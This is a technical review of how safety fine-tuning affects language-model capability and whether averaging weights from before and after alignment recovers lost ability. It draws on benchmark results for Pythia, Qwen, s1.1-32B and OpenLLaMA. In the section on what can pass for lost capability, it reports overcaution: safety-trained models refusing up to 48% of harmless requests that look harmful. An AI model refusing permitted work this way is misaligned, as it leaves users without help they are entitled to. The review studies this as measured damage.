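Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more symmetries than simple networks. In an attention layer, the model multiplies a "query" number by a "key" number, and only the product matters. One model might use 2 and 2 where another uses 4 and 1. Both get 4, but averaging gives 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5. The same holds for whole matrices of queries and keys. Rotating the coordinates that all the layers use to pass information to each other also leaves every output unchanged.

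Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, handled these symmetries together. They first matched the weights of two models, then used gradient descent to adjust the continuous symmetries of both to lower the loss at random points on the line between them. Because these are symmetries, neither step changes how either model behaves.

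One of their pairs was two versions of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Li and Shen measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). Both models scored about 13 on Wikipedia articles. The plain average of their weights scored 558. Aligning the weights first reduced this to 15.7 and lowered the loss barrier from 3.74 to 0.18. For a pair of OLMo-7B models, the barrier fell from 8.10 to 1.53, but the worst average still had a perplexity of 52, compared with about 11 for the models themselves. Matching the weights without the learned step did not help the smaller Pythia-1B, whose barrier went from 4.60 to 4.75.

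The low barriers probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because Li and Shen used Wikipedia text both to tune the symmetries and to measure the barriers. A tenth of the way from either original model to the other, the averaged Pythia-6.9B model had a perplexity below 10, better than both originals. This improvement would be odd if alignment had only removed the barrier between them, and it suggests that the tuning also fitted the averaged models to Wikipedia-like text.

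A model and its fine-tuned copy already share coordinates, so averaging them doesn't require this alignment. Most of the barrier between unrelated models seems to come from mismatched coordinates, so a barrier between a model and its fine-tuned copy is more likely to come from what the copy learned during fine-tuning.

### What two smooth curves predict

Suppose there is no barrier and both losses are as simple as possible. Let L_c be the loss on capability and L_s the loss on safety. Assume that the model before safety fine-tuning (α=0) has the lowest L_c on the line, that the model after it (α=1) has the lowest L_s, and that both losses are quadratic in α. A quadratic with its minimum at α=0 has no linear term, so

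L_c(α) = L_c(0) + C·α²,

and setting α=1 shows that C = L_c(1) − L_c(0), the full capability cost of the fine-tuning. In the same way,

L_s(α) = L_s(1) + S·(1−α)²,

where S = L_s(0) − L_s(1) is the full safety gain. The averaged model therefore pays α² of the capability cost and falls short of the safety gain by (1−α)². At α=0.9 it still pays 81% of the cost, so it has recovered 19%, and it has given up 1% of the safety gain.

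| α | Capability cost recovered, 1−α² | Safety gain given up, (1−α)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 49% |

Near α=1, a small step back from the safety-trained weights loses almost no safety, because the safety curve is flat at its minimum, while the capability curve is at its steepest there. The trade-off worsens as α falls. At a given α, the share of lost capability that a small further step recovers is α/(1−α) times the share of the safety gain that it loses. This ratio is nine to one at α=0.9 and one to one at α=0.5. Below α=0.5, each step loses more than it recovers if the two shares are weighted equally.

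The shares in the table don't depend on how many weights the model has. Near a minimum, moving the weights by αΔ, where Δ is the task vector, raises the loss by about ½α²·ΔᵀHΔ. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The number of weights and the curvature affect only the constant C = ½ΔᵀHΔ, which scales the rise in loss by the same factor at every α.

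The table also cannot give the size of the loss, because C and S drop out of it. It predicts how a repair should go once there is a model to repair. This prediction is still useful because experiments on language models could show that it is wrong, and later sections compare it with measured curves for capability and safety.

### Where the assumptions can fail

*The starting model may not be the most capable one on the line.* Optimisers stop where the slope is small, usually with some direction of improvement left. If safety fine-tuning moves partly along such a direction, capability rises at first as α increases from zero, then falls. The best average then outperforms both endpoints, as it did for CLIP under distribution shift. If capability is already falling at α=0, the curve is closer to a straight line and averaging recovers less. If the curve is completely straight, α=0.9 recovers 10%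 of the lost capability instead of 19%. A base model is an extreme case on a test that requires following instructions, because it may score worse than the fine-tuned model, in which case there is no loss to recover.

*The fine-tuned model may not be at the minimum of its safety loss.* Developers often stop early, and RLHF deliberately penalizes drift from the starting model. Suppose the minimum lies beyond the end of the run, at α=1.5, so that the loss is proportional to (1.5−α)². The loss falls from 2.25 at the start (α=0) to 0.25 at the end (α=1), a gain of 2. At α=0.9 it is 0.36, so 0.11 of the gain is lost, or 5.5%. That is more than five times the figure in the table. If the run went past the minimum, stepping back improves safety at first.

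*The curves may not be quadratic over the whole distance.* Any smooth curve looks quadratic close enough to its minimum, but a long fine-tuning run may move the weights too far for this to hold. If a barrier of higher loss lies between the two endpoints, their average can be worse than both, and the table's values are then wrong in sign as well as size.

*Benchmarks count right and wrong answers.* This is the most serious difficulty because it remains even if the other assumptions hold exactly. The loss changes smoothly as a model assigns less probability to a correct answer, but the score changes only when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the correct one. Suppose the capability loss follows C·α² exactly, and every question the model lost through safety fine-tuning flips to wrong when the loss has risen by 90% of C. At α=0.9 the loss has risen by only 81% of C, so the model recovers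 all the lost questions, whereas the table gives 19%. If they all flip at 10% of C instead, the model recovers none of them at α=0.9, and the developer has to lower α to about 0.32, where the table gives a safety shortfall of 46%.

Refusals also have thresholds, because a model either complies with a harmful request or doesn't. The safety score can therefore stay perfect for some distance along the path between the two sets of weights and then drop quickly. With identical smooth losses, interpolation can recover capability with almost no loss of safety on one pair of benchmarks and give no useful recovery on another. A measured curve that disagrees with the table may be evidence against the quadratic approximation, or it may only show where the model's answers to that benchmark's questions change.

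### Basins in language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, show how different the two kinds of measurement look. They added random noise to all the weights at once in the chat versions of three models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with seven or eight billion weights. At each noise level they ran four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, HumanEval for programming, and AdvBench for refusing harmful requests.

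The scores stayed almost constant until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general score at 0.76 until the noise on each weight reached a typical size of 0.0015. The term "basin" fits the programming score less well, because it fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, then to 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

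When they scored the same model by likelihood, the probability it assigned to the right text, the curve was smooth, with no flat floor. Thresholds like those in the last example explain part of the difference, though Chen and colleagues argue that they don't explain all of it. Inside the basin, the noisy models often phrased their answers differently but still gave the right answer, or still refused. Whatever the full explanation, a plot of likelihood may look roughly quadratic where a plot of accuracy shows a plateau and then a sharp drop.

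Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, hardly had a basin, and the 32-billion model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. This is encouraging for averaging, since larger models should tolerate more movement in their weights, but the evidence comes from one family of models.

Basin width also differed between abilities. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-ability basin, and the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was the narrow one. A developer who tested only general knowledge while moving the weights could miss a loss of programming ability in Llama or Qwen, or a loss of safety in Mistral.

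All of these widths are for random directions, but training does not move at random, so Chen and colleagues also plotted the scores along the directions of real fine-tuning runs. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions that differs more from the original training data, gave a narrower and steeper safety basin. Fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws gave a much narrower safety basin than fine-tuning on sound code, although the basins for general knowledge were about as wide as each other. Every model also has some direction in which even a small step ruins all abilities at once, but ordinary training rarely follows it.

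Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities if it stays within the basin. To support this, they compare how far training moves the weights with the size of the basin. They take that size to be about 251, the total distance produced by noise of size 0.003 on each of Qwen's roughly seven billion weights. One epoch of Alpaca training moved the weights by about 3 and the long-context training moved them by 152, so both stayed well inside the basin.

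The same comparison also provides evidence against using distance in this way. The Qwen2.5-7B base model is only 26 units from the chat model, about a tenth of the way to the edge of the basin. If distance were what mattered, the base model should answer and refuse about as well as the chat model. Yet Chen and colleagues left base models out of all their benchmarks because these models could not hold a conversation. The line back to the base model differs from a random direction because everything that post-training added has to disappear along it by α=0. The width of the basin in random directions is therefore of little use for predicting how far one can move along that line before the model stops refusing.

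Their mathematical guarantee doesn't fill this gap. It limits how much a noise-averaged version of the model can lose when its weights move a given distance in any direction. Because it covers even the worst direction, it protects Qwen only up to a distance of about 0.01, and even a very gentle Alpaca run moved the weights 25 times as far.

### A clear line for one measure

There are also exceptions among language models to the rule that a shared start removes barriers. Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT, an early language model, that were fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the small final layer.

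The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but had learned different strategies. Some had largely learned to say "yes" whenever the two sentences use the same words, so they would accept the pair "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer". Others took account of the grammar. The difference showed up on a diagnostic set of sentence pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

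Juneja and colleagues then drew lines between the weights of copies among the five best and the five worst on that diagnostic set. Lines within either group had no barrier, but lines between the groups tended to have large ones. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary test data, where the models had looked alike. They found similar groups in a task about duplicate questions and, more rarely, in one about grammatical sentences. Longer training did not merge the groups. A model near the border could still drift across, but those deep inside a group became more settled in it.

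Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment method of Ainsworth and colleagues and found that the units were already in matching order. The method may have missed some reordering, but mismatched units are an unlikely explanation for the barrier, which seems to come from the difference in what the models had learned. Juneja and colleagues suggest that this could be why averaging fine-tuned models has helped less with text classifiers than with image classifiers.

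Along the line between two models that relied on the shortcut, loss on the diagnostic set improved markedly towards the middle, but accuracy on the same set did not reliably improve. Ainsworth and colleagues saw something similar when they aligned and merged two image classifiers trained on separate data. The merged network had a lower test loss than either parent but no better accuracy.

In modern language models, an averaged model can keep most of its ability to predict text and still lose much of its ability to answer questions. Li and Shen's alignment reduced the barrier between two Pythia-1B models from 4.60 to 0.23 on Wikipedia text. But on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the original model scored 83.9% and the average of the aligned models scored 64.4%. On an easier set of school science questions, the score fell from 56.7% to 37.2%, while averaging without alignment gave 29.1%.

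A line with no barrier on one measure may therefore have one on another, and safety fine-tuning could easily produce such a mismatch. Two models might refuse the same plainly worded harmful requests, one because it detects certain words and the other because it detects the user's intent. Juneja and colleagues did not study refusals, so it is not known whether a barrier would separate these two models. If one does, a flat curve on a mathematics benchmark, or even on plainly worded harmful requests, would not reveal it. A developer would also have to test each candidate average on disguised requests.

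## How much capability does safety fine-tuning cost?

Measured losses range from nothing to about half of a model's reasoning accuracy. The largest loss came from a short, intensive fine-tuning run on refusals alone. Researchers may also have counted other problems as lost capability, such as a model ending its reasoning too early on questions it could still answer.

### Early measurements, 2021 to 2023

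The first measurements come from models far weaker than today's, and none of them isolated safety training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic, mainly measured how a prompt affected capability. The researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each test question. On two sets of programming problems, this prompt made small models clearly worse but improved models with 13 and 52 billion weights. The assistant never refused a harmful request in the sample conversations, so the result has little to do with safety training.

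In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models by rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness together. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, improved when the prompt contained only the question (zero-shot testing) and stayed level when it also contained worked examples (few-shot testing). Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

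The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results suggests what the large models gained from RLHF. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer the test requires. If the advantage of RLHF disappears once the examples supply that information, RLHF probably taught the model to recognise the task and added little knowledge. The programming results fit this reading. RLHF raised the largest model's score on HumanEval, but Bai and colleagues got a slightly better score by giving the original model a good prompt. A model's average score can therefore stay the same even when it has lost some capability, because better task recognition offsets the loss.

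OpenAI did find losses in a large model. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Mixing pre-training text into RLHF greatly reduced these losses, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. But InstructGPT, the resulting model, had no harmlessness training, as Bai and colleagues point out, so its losses were an alignment tax rather than a safety tax. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's average exam scores were nearly equal before and after RLHF.

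### The largest reported loss

The question came up again with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Huang and colleagues mainly studied s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training the ordinary chat model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked reasoning. That training had improved its reasoning but also made it much more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues tried to make it safe again by fine-tuning all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests and refusals, with five passes through the data and a learning rate of 5·10⁻⁵.

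They did this with two datasets, DirectRefusal and a sample from SafeChain. Every refusal in DirectRefusal follows the same thought, "I should not answer this question!" In the SafeChain sample, the model reasons at length about the particular request before it refuses. The tests were AIME24 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer, according to an automatic classifier.

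| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain sample | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Fine-tuning on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. Fine-tuning on refusals with long reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions, nearly twice the rate of the chat model it came from.

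The first loss is too large to be due to chance. On MATH500 alone, the model's correct answers fell from 458 to 244. The second loss is less certain, because nearly half of the 7-point drop comes from AIME24, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve. Huang and colleagues report only one run for each dataset. Still, scores on the other two tests also fell.

They repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from the same chat model, reporting GPQA as the only capability benchmark. Both lost about 15 points after fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. After fine-tuning on the SafeChain sample, one of them, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1, lost only one point, from 55.6 to 54.5, or two questions out of 198. Its harmful score also changed little, from 50.7 to 42.1.

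The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on the SafeChain sample, and its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5. The model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, so this run doesn't fit the trade-off between safety and reasoning that Huang and colleagues infer from their results.

### The dispute over SafeChain

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported that their data left reasoning intact. They trained two smaller DeepSeek-distilled models, with seven and eight billion weights, on all 40,000 of their examples. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, changed by no more than half a point. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the seven-billion-weight model gained 0.2 points and the eight-billion-weight model lost 3.4. Huang and colleagues say their own results contradict the finding that reasoning was left intact.

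The two experiments are too different to contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues used a fifth of Huang and colleagues' learning rate and went through the data twice instead of five times. More than half of Jiang and colleagues' examples were harmless requests with ordinary answers, whereas Huang and colleagues selected only harmful requests. The results agree where the models are most alike, since Huang and colleagues' own DeepSeek-distilled model lost almost no capability.

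Huang and colleagues suggest that this exception arose because a DeepSeek-distilled model with 70 billion weights wrote the SafeChain answers, which therefore probably resemble what a smaller model from the same family would write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* bases its data-rewriting remedy on the same idea. Another possible explanation is that s1.1-32B and LIMO learned to reason from very small datasets, which may have left the skill easier to overwrite. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

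SafeChain found that the capability loss depended on which answers were used for training. When Jiang and colleagues kept the same 40,000 requests but replaced the answers with safe ones from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that does not write out long reasoning, LiveCodeBench scores fell from 39.3 to 14.5 in the smaller model and from 40.4 to 17.4 in the larger. The original answers caused no loss under the same training recipe.

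Training on the GPT-3.5 answers also made the models much safer than training on SafeChain, which preserved their reasoning. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the smaller model responded safely 36% of the time before either kind of training, 53% after SafeChain, and 95% after the GPT-3.5 answers. Measuring how much of the extra capability loss came from the style of the answers would require comparing two runs that end equally safe.

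### Smaller losses

Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and left open whether reinforcement learning would cause the same capability loss. Sun and colleagues have since compared several methods on DeepSeek-distilled models of three sizes. STAR-1 is supervised fine-tuning on reasoned refusals. The others use reinforcement learning, and the versions of PPO and GRPO here reward a response only for being safe. The table shows how many points each model's average score changed after safety training, across five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

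| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-align | −2.0 | −5.5 | −9.0 |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| PPO | −1.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

None of these losses comes near 31 points. The 2022 pattern, in which larger models lost less capability, doesn't hold: Alpha-align did the most harm to the largest model, while PPO and GRPO did the most harm to the middle-sized one. Sun and colleagues designed SAVeR² and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, so there is reason for some caution about its lead.

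The figures for SAVeR² are also net effects. The method trains on mathematics and programming problems alongside the safety data, and these problems can offset damage from the rest of the training. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8 on MATH-500 and 39.8 on LiveCodeBench. After training without the reasoning problems, it scored 90.6 and 30.1. With the problems included, the average loss was only 0.7 points and the MATH-500 score recovered fully, but the LiveCodeBench score was still six points below its original level.

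Sun and colleagues also trained R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while the share of safe responses on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%. Before-and-after measurements are rare for models this large, but they measured capability with only one test, which covers knowledge more than long reasoning.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, also report small differences, but between two methods of safety training rather than before and after training. They started from three "abliterated" models, which are chat models whose built-in tendency to refuse has been removed. They trained one copy of each with ordinary DPO on safe and unsafe answers, and another on the same data in stages from easy to hard. The staged copies were safer but scored lower on MMLU than the ordinary DPO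 copies, by 2.0 points for Llama, 0.9 for Qwen and 3.0 for Yi. On HellaSwag, the staged copy scored 3.2 points lower for Llama and slightly higher for the other two.

Both models in each of these comparisons have had safety training, so the differences measure only how much more capability is lost with the staged method than with ordinary DPO. Kumar and colleagues give no MMLU or HellaSwag scores from before either kind of training, so the total loss is unknown. If ordinary DPO had already lowered Llama's MMLU score by five points, the total loss with the staged method would be seven, and if DPO had raised the score by two, the total would be zero. The study therefore doesn't show that safety training lowers scores by one to three points, although a reader could easily take it that way.

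### What can pass for lost capability

A benchmark marks a response wrong whenever the expected answer is missing. The model may no longer be able to work out the answer, but there are other explanations, which call for different remedies.

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Sun and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests that look harmful. It refused 5% of them before safety training, 35% after STAR-1, and 48% after SAVeR² without special countermeasures. This SAVeR² version has the same safety scores as the SAVeR² model in the table above, so it is apparently the one whose reasoning average fell by only 0.7 points. Mathematics tests hardly detect this kind of damage, but users would notice it. Adding harmless requests that look harmful to the training data lowered the refusal rate from 48% to 22%.

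Refusals on a science test could be mistaken for lost knowledge. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before safety training. Afterwards it refuses 12 and answers 70 of the other 88 correctly. If the original model also got 70 of those 88 right, refusals account for the whole ten-point loss. The comparison has to use the same attempted questions for both models, because the refused ones may be unusually easy or hard.

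Evasion is harder to count than open refusal. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish equivalent of the English "f-word", and it found one that begins with f. After training on the SafeChain sample, the model replied that Spanish had no direct equivalent beginning with that letter. Huang and colleagues suggest that weaker reasoning may be the cause, but reluctance would produce the same reply, and one example is not enough to distinguish between them.

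A model trained on terse answers may learn to reason briefly about everything, and the GPT-3.5 experiment fits this explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model's score collapsed on LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems, but rose from 39.0 to 62.2 on HumanEval, which asks for short functions. Shorter reasoning would mainly hurt performance on contest problems, whereas forgetting how to program should have lowered both scores.

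Shorter reasoning can itself produce much of the gain in safety. Jiang and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter model before safety fine-tuning and forced its reasoning to be empty, without changing any weights. Its rate of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36% to nearly 100%. Training that only shortens a model's reasoning could therefore raise its safety score and lower its mathematics score at the same time, which would look like a trade-off between safety and intelligence.

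Two tests would show whether the safety-trained model is less accurate because it reasons more briefly. One is to force the original model to reason as briefly and see whether its accuracy falls as far. The other is to make the safety-trained model reason for longer. If its accuracy returns, the ability was not lost in safety training. Jiang and colleagues already have a method for extending reasoning, which deletes the end-of-reasoning marker and can insert "Wait", up to ten times or until the model has written 10,000 tokens. They used it to study safety, but it would work equally well here.

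**Answer format.** The 24-point rise on HumanEval after training on SafeChain is suspicious, because that data is meant to teach safety, not programming. The starting score also looks wrong. Jiang and colleagues measured 39.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model before safety training, while Sun and colleagues measured 89.6 for the same model. The weights were identical, so the 50-point gap must come from the testing. Jiang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token and penalised repetition on programming tests, and either choice may have led to badly formed answers. Their safety training may then have corrected the format of the answers without improving the model's programming.

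*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reports that formatting details changed scores on one language test by much more than the alignment prompt did. A careful study would read a sample of the answers that became wrong after fine-tuning, accept correct answers in any format, and repeat the test with worked examples in the prompt. If the examples restore the score, the model probably still had the knowledge and had only lost the format.

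A high learning rate can damage a model regardless of the training data, as it did in the CLIP experiments. Huang and colleagues tried only one training setting, so part of the 31-point drop they found may come from aggressively training all the weights for five passes over a very narrow set of texts.

Control runs on harmless data would help separate the effects of the training settings, short answers and learning to refuse. Suppose a model scores 63 before fine-tuning. With the same settings each time, it scores 60 after training on harmless questions with long answers, 40 after training on the same questions with one-line answers, and 32 after training on short refusals. Then 3 points of the loss would come from the training settings, 20 from brevity and 8 from learning to refuse. The real proportions for s1.1-32B are unknown.

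If the loss remains after all these checks, the model is more likely to have lost the ability itself. Another test is to let both models try each problem many times, because a model that has only become less likely to find a solution should still find it in some attempts. Bai and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per programming problem, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and found that their largest RLHF model stayed ahead of the original throughout. None of the recent losses above has been tested this way.

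### What the size of the loss depends on

The measurements don't show that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" reduce capability, although Wang and colleagues define the safety tax that way. They suggest that the loss depends heavily on the training data. Training on answers in a style unlike the model's own did far more harm than training on answers similar to its own. Including other kinds of problem reduced the damage, which fits the small effect of safety data in *Tulu 3*'s large mixture.

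The measured loss depends almost as much on the test. Averages over several benchmarks repeatedly hid losses on LiveCodeBench, which seems to need the long reasoning that safety data can disrupt. Accuracy doesn't capture other losses, such as refusals of harmless requests and the poorer calibration that Hu and colleagues found in Gemma and Qwen models after post-training.

The amount of safety gained poorly predicts how much capability is lost. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, Alpha-align caused the largest capability loss of the five rival methods and produced the least safe model. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the staged method cut harmful responses by 25 points in Qwen and 8 in Yi, yet the difference on MMLU was three times as large in Yi. Within one model, stronger refusals often came with a larger capability loss, as in s1.1-32B, but this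 relation does not hold across models or methods.

To forecast the loss, a developer needs to know the fine-tuning data as well as the model and the safety target. Two runs that aim for the same refusal rate could differ by tens of points in reasoning if one trains on terse refusals and the other on responses written in the model's own style, mixed with mathematics problems.

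## Does averaging the weights before and after alignment bring capability back?

Averaging brings some capability back, but it also removes abilities that alignment training added. Lin and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after RLHF alone and got a better trade-off between alignment and capability than almost any other method. Hu and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after all of post-training and found models that beat both of the originals on some benchmarks while losing tens of points on others. Both studies measured the alignment tax rather than the safety tax.

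### Averaging against its rivals

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions. They then trained it on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, mainly by rejection sampling. The full run had ten rounds. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

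The tax was measured with tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (four sets of questions) and French-to-English translation. Reading and translation scores kept falling as the reward rose. Common sense scores rose at first and then fell, but they varied by only about a point and a half. The reading scores were low throughout, roughly 11 to 18 out of 100. They measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to answer in full sentences can score lower without understanding less.

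The other methods were early stopping, penalties on the distance from the original weights, LoRA, a moving average of the weights during training, and distillation, which penalises the model when its outputs differ from the original model's. All of them reduced the capability loss but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights before and after RLHF lost less reward for the same capability than nearly all of them. The distance penalties did worse than averaging, as they had with CLIP.

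The comparison is somewhat biased towards averaging. Averaging needs one training run, after which trying a new value of α requires only an evaluation. Early stopping can also reuse checkpoints saved during one run, but each strength of a penalty needs its own run, and Lin and colleagues tried only three to five strengths of each penalty. They also trained the penalised models differently, by fine-tuning the starting model on the best answers collected during the original run. Still, it is a real advantage for a developer that averaging needs less compute and lets them choose α after training.

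Mixing pre-training text into RLHF, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, was a stronger competitor to averaging. It did better than averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation, even when the model saw four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample of pre-training text was too small to cover every ability. With 400 million tokens of RLHF data, the largest sample was 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pre-training. A developer who knows which abilities are at risk could choose pre-training text that covers them, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

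Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with the KL penalty, which RLHF usually includes to keep the model's outputs close to those of the original model. With PPO, a stronger penalty preserved more reading ability, but averaging preserved more at the same reward. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with rejection sampling because PPO was hard to train. Models often collapsed when the penalty was weak, and Lin and colleagues kept the best of three runs.

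Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), of Alibaba's Qwen team, also report that interpolating between a model's weights before and after RLHF reduces the alignment tax but also lowers reward. They therefore moved the merging into training, using an optimiser that combines the model being trained with the starting model at every step. They aimed to increase reward while preserving more of the model's original abilities.

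### Which way does α=0.2 point?

Lin and colleagues recommend α=0.2, which they found reduces the tax without hurting alignment. In their printed formula, (1−α)θ0 + αθ, this value would put 80% of the average on the weights from before RLHF. On the quadratic curves derived earlier, the averaged model would lose 64% of what RLHF gained.

The paper's plots suggest the opposite meaning, that α is probably the share of the *original* weights. During training the reward rose from about 5 to nearly 7, and the averaged models with α between 0.2 and 0.4 have rewards of about 6.6 to 7. A model with only a fifth of the RLHF change would be unlikely to keep almost all of the reward. If so, the recommended setting is α=0.8 in this report's notation. Under the quadratic curves, the model would then recover 36% of the lost capability and lose 4% of the reward gain, which is much closer to what the paper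 describes.

A second formula has a similar problem. In the layer-by-layer method described below, the ratios for the different parts must *average* α according to the text, but they *add up* to α in the printed formula. When applying the recommendation, testing both directions is safer than trusting the notation.

### Feature diversity and the lower layers

To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues adapt a theory from image classification. Suppose one model recognises dogs by their shape and another by the texture of their fur. The two clues rarely fail on the same picture, so a model that uses both makes fewer mistakes.

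In the mathematical version, each model relies on n features, n_o of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. If the two tasks have the same labels, the accuracy of each model alone is

F_p( (1−p)·√n ),

and the accuracy of the averaged model is

F_p( √2·(1−p)·n / √(n + n_o) ),

where F_p is a function that rises with its input. Averaging therefore multiplies the input by √(2n/(n + n_o)). With ten features each and none in common, the factor is 1.41. With five in common it is 1.15, and with all ten in common it is 1, which means no gain. If the tasks have no labels in common, averaging leaves both accuracies unchanged, because each model's features say nothing about the other's task. Proposition 5.1 states the difference between these two cases: averaging helps more when the tasks are similar, and less when the models already use the same features.

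The theory covers a one-layer classifier and applies only loosely to RLHF. In the cases it considers, averaging does not make a model worse at its own task, so the theory cannot explain the loss of reward seen in the experiments. It also predicts little gain when the two models share most of their features, as a model and its fine-tuned copy presumably do.

Lin and colleagues reasoned that tasks should be most alike in a language model's early layers, which handle things every task needs, such as representing words. They split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged the weights from before and after RLHF in one block at a time, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both reading and reward, a result they call "magical". The result also held for models trained with DPO and PPO.

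This is consistent with the theory, but another explanation also fits. RLHF may have changed the early layers in ways that did little to increase the reward and somewhat harmed other capabilities. Undoing those changes would then help whether or not the two sets of features were diverse. Rerunning RLHF with the early layers frozen would help separate the two explanations. If the frozen model does as well as the averaged one, combining features was unnecessary.

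### A separate ratio for each block

Since the blocks behaved differently, Lin and colleagues gave each its own ratio, a method they call heterogeneous model averaging. One mixture might keep 30% of the RLHF weights in the first block, 50% in the second and 70% in the third, for an average of 50%. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model with RLHF as usual.
2. Let the trained model answer prompts from the RLHF data, and keep about 2,000 answers drawn from the 5,000 with the highest reward.
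3. Choose the average ratio, which sets how far to move back towards the original weights overall.
4. Adjust the three block ratios, holding their average fixed, to make the mixed model as likely as possible to produce the kept answers.

The fixed average is supposed to protect capability while the last step recovers reward, and no step uses a capability test. The method improved on uniform averaging for all three training algorithms. Splitting the model into six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than splitting it into three, because the extra freedom raised reward further but lowered reading scores. An existing method that instead tunes every layer's ratio on a capability test did badly on abilities outside that test. When Lin and colleagues tuned it on reading, it did little to preserve common sense.

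They also tried the block-by-block method on two larger public models that other developers had trained with DPO. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against its own, and the score is how often the model's answers won. Each cell shows the score before averaging, then the score after.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% → 9.32% | 11.3% → 11.5% |
| Reading | 37.47 → 38.93 | 41.15 → 42.45 |
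| Common sense | 66.34 → 66.55 | 66.3 → 66.4 |
| Translation | 36.55 → 37.23 | 38.09 → 38.71 |

All eight scores improved, but several of the changes are too small to mean much alone. The comparison leaves out the models before DPO, so we can't tell what share of the tax averaging recovered. In a wider sweep of Zephyr-7B-β, reading scores reached roughly 42, which suggests the averaged model's 38.93 was well short of full recovery. Lin and colleagues write that their method has not fully eliminated the tax.

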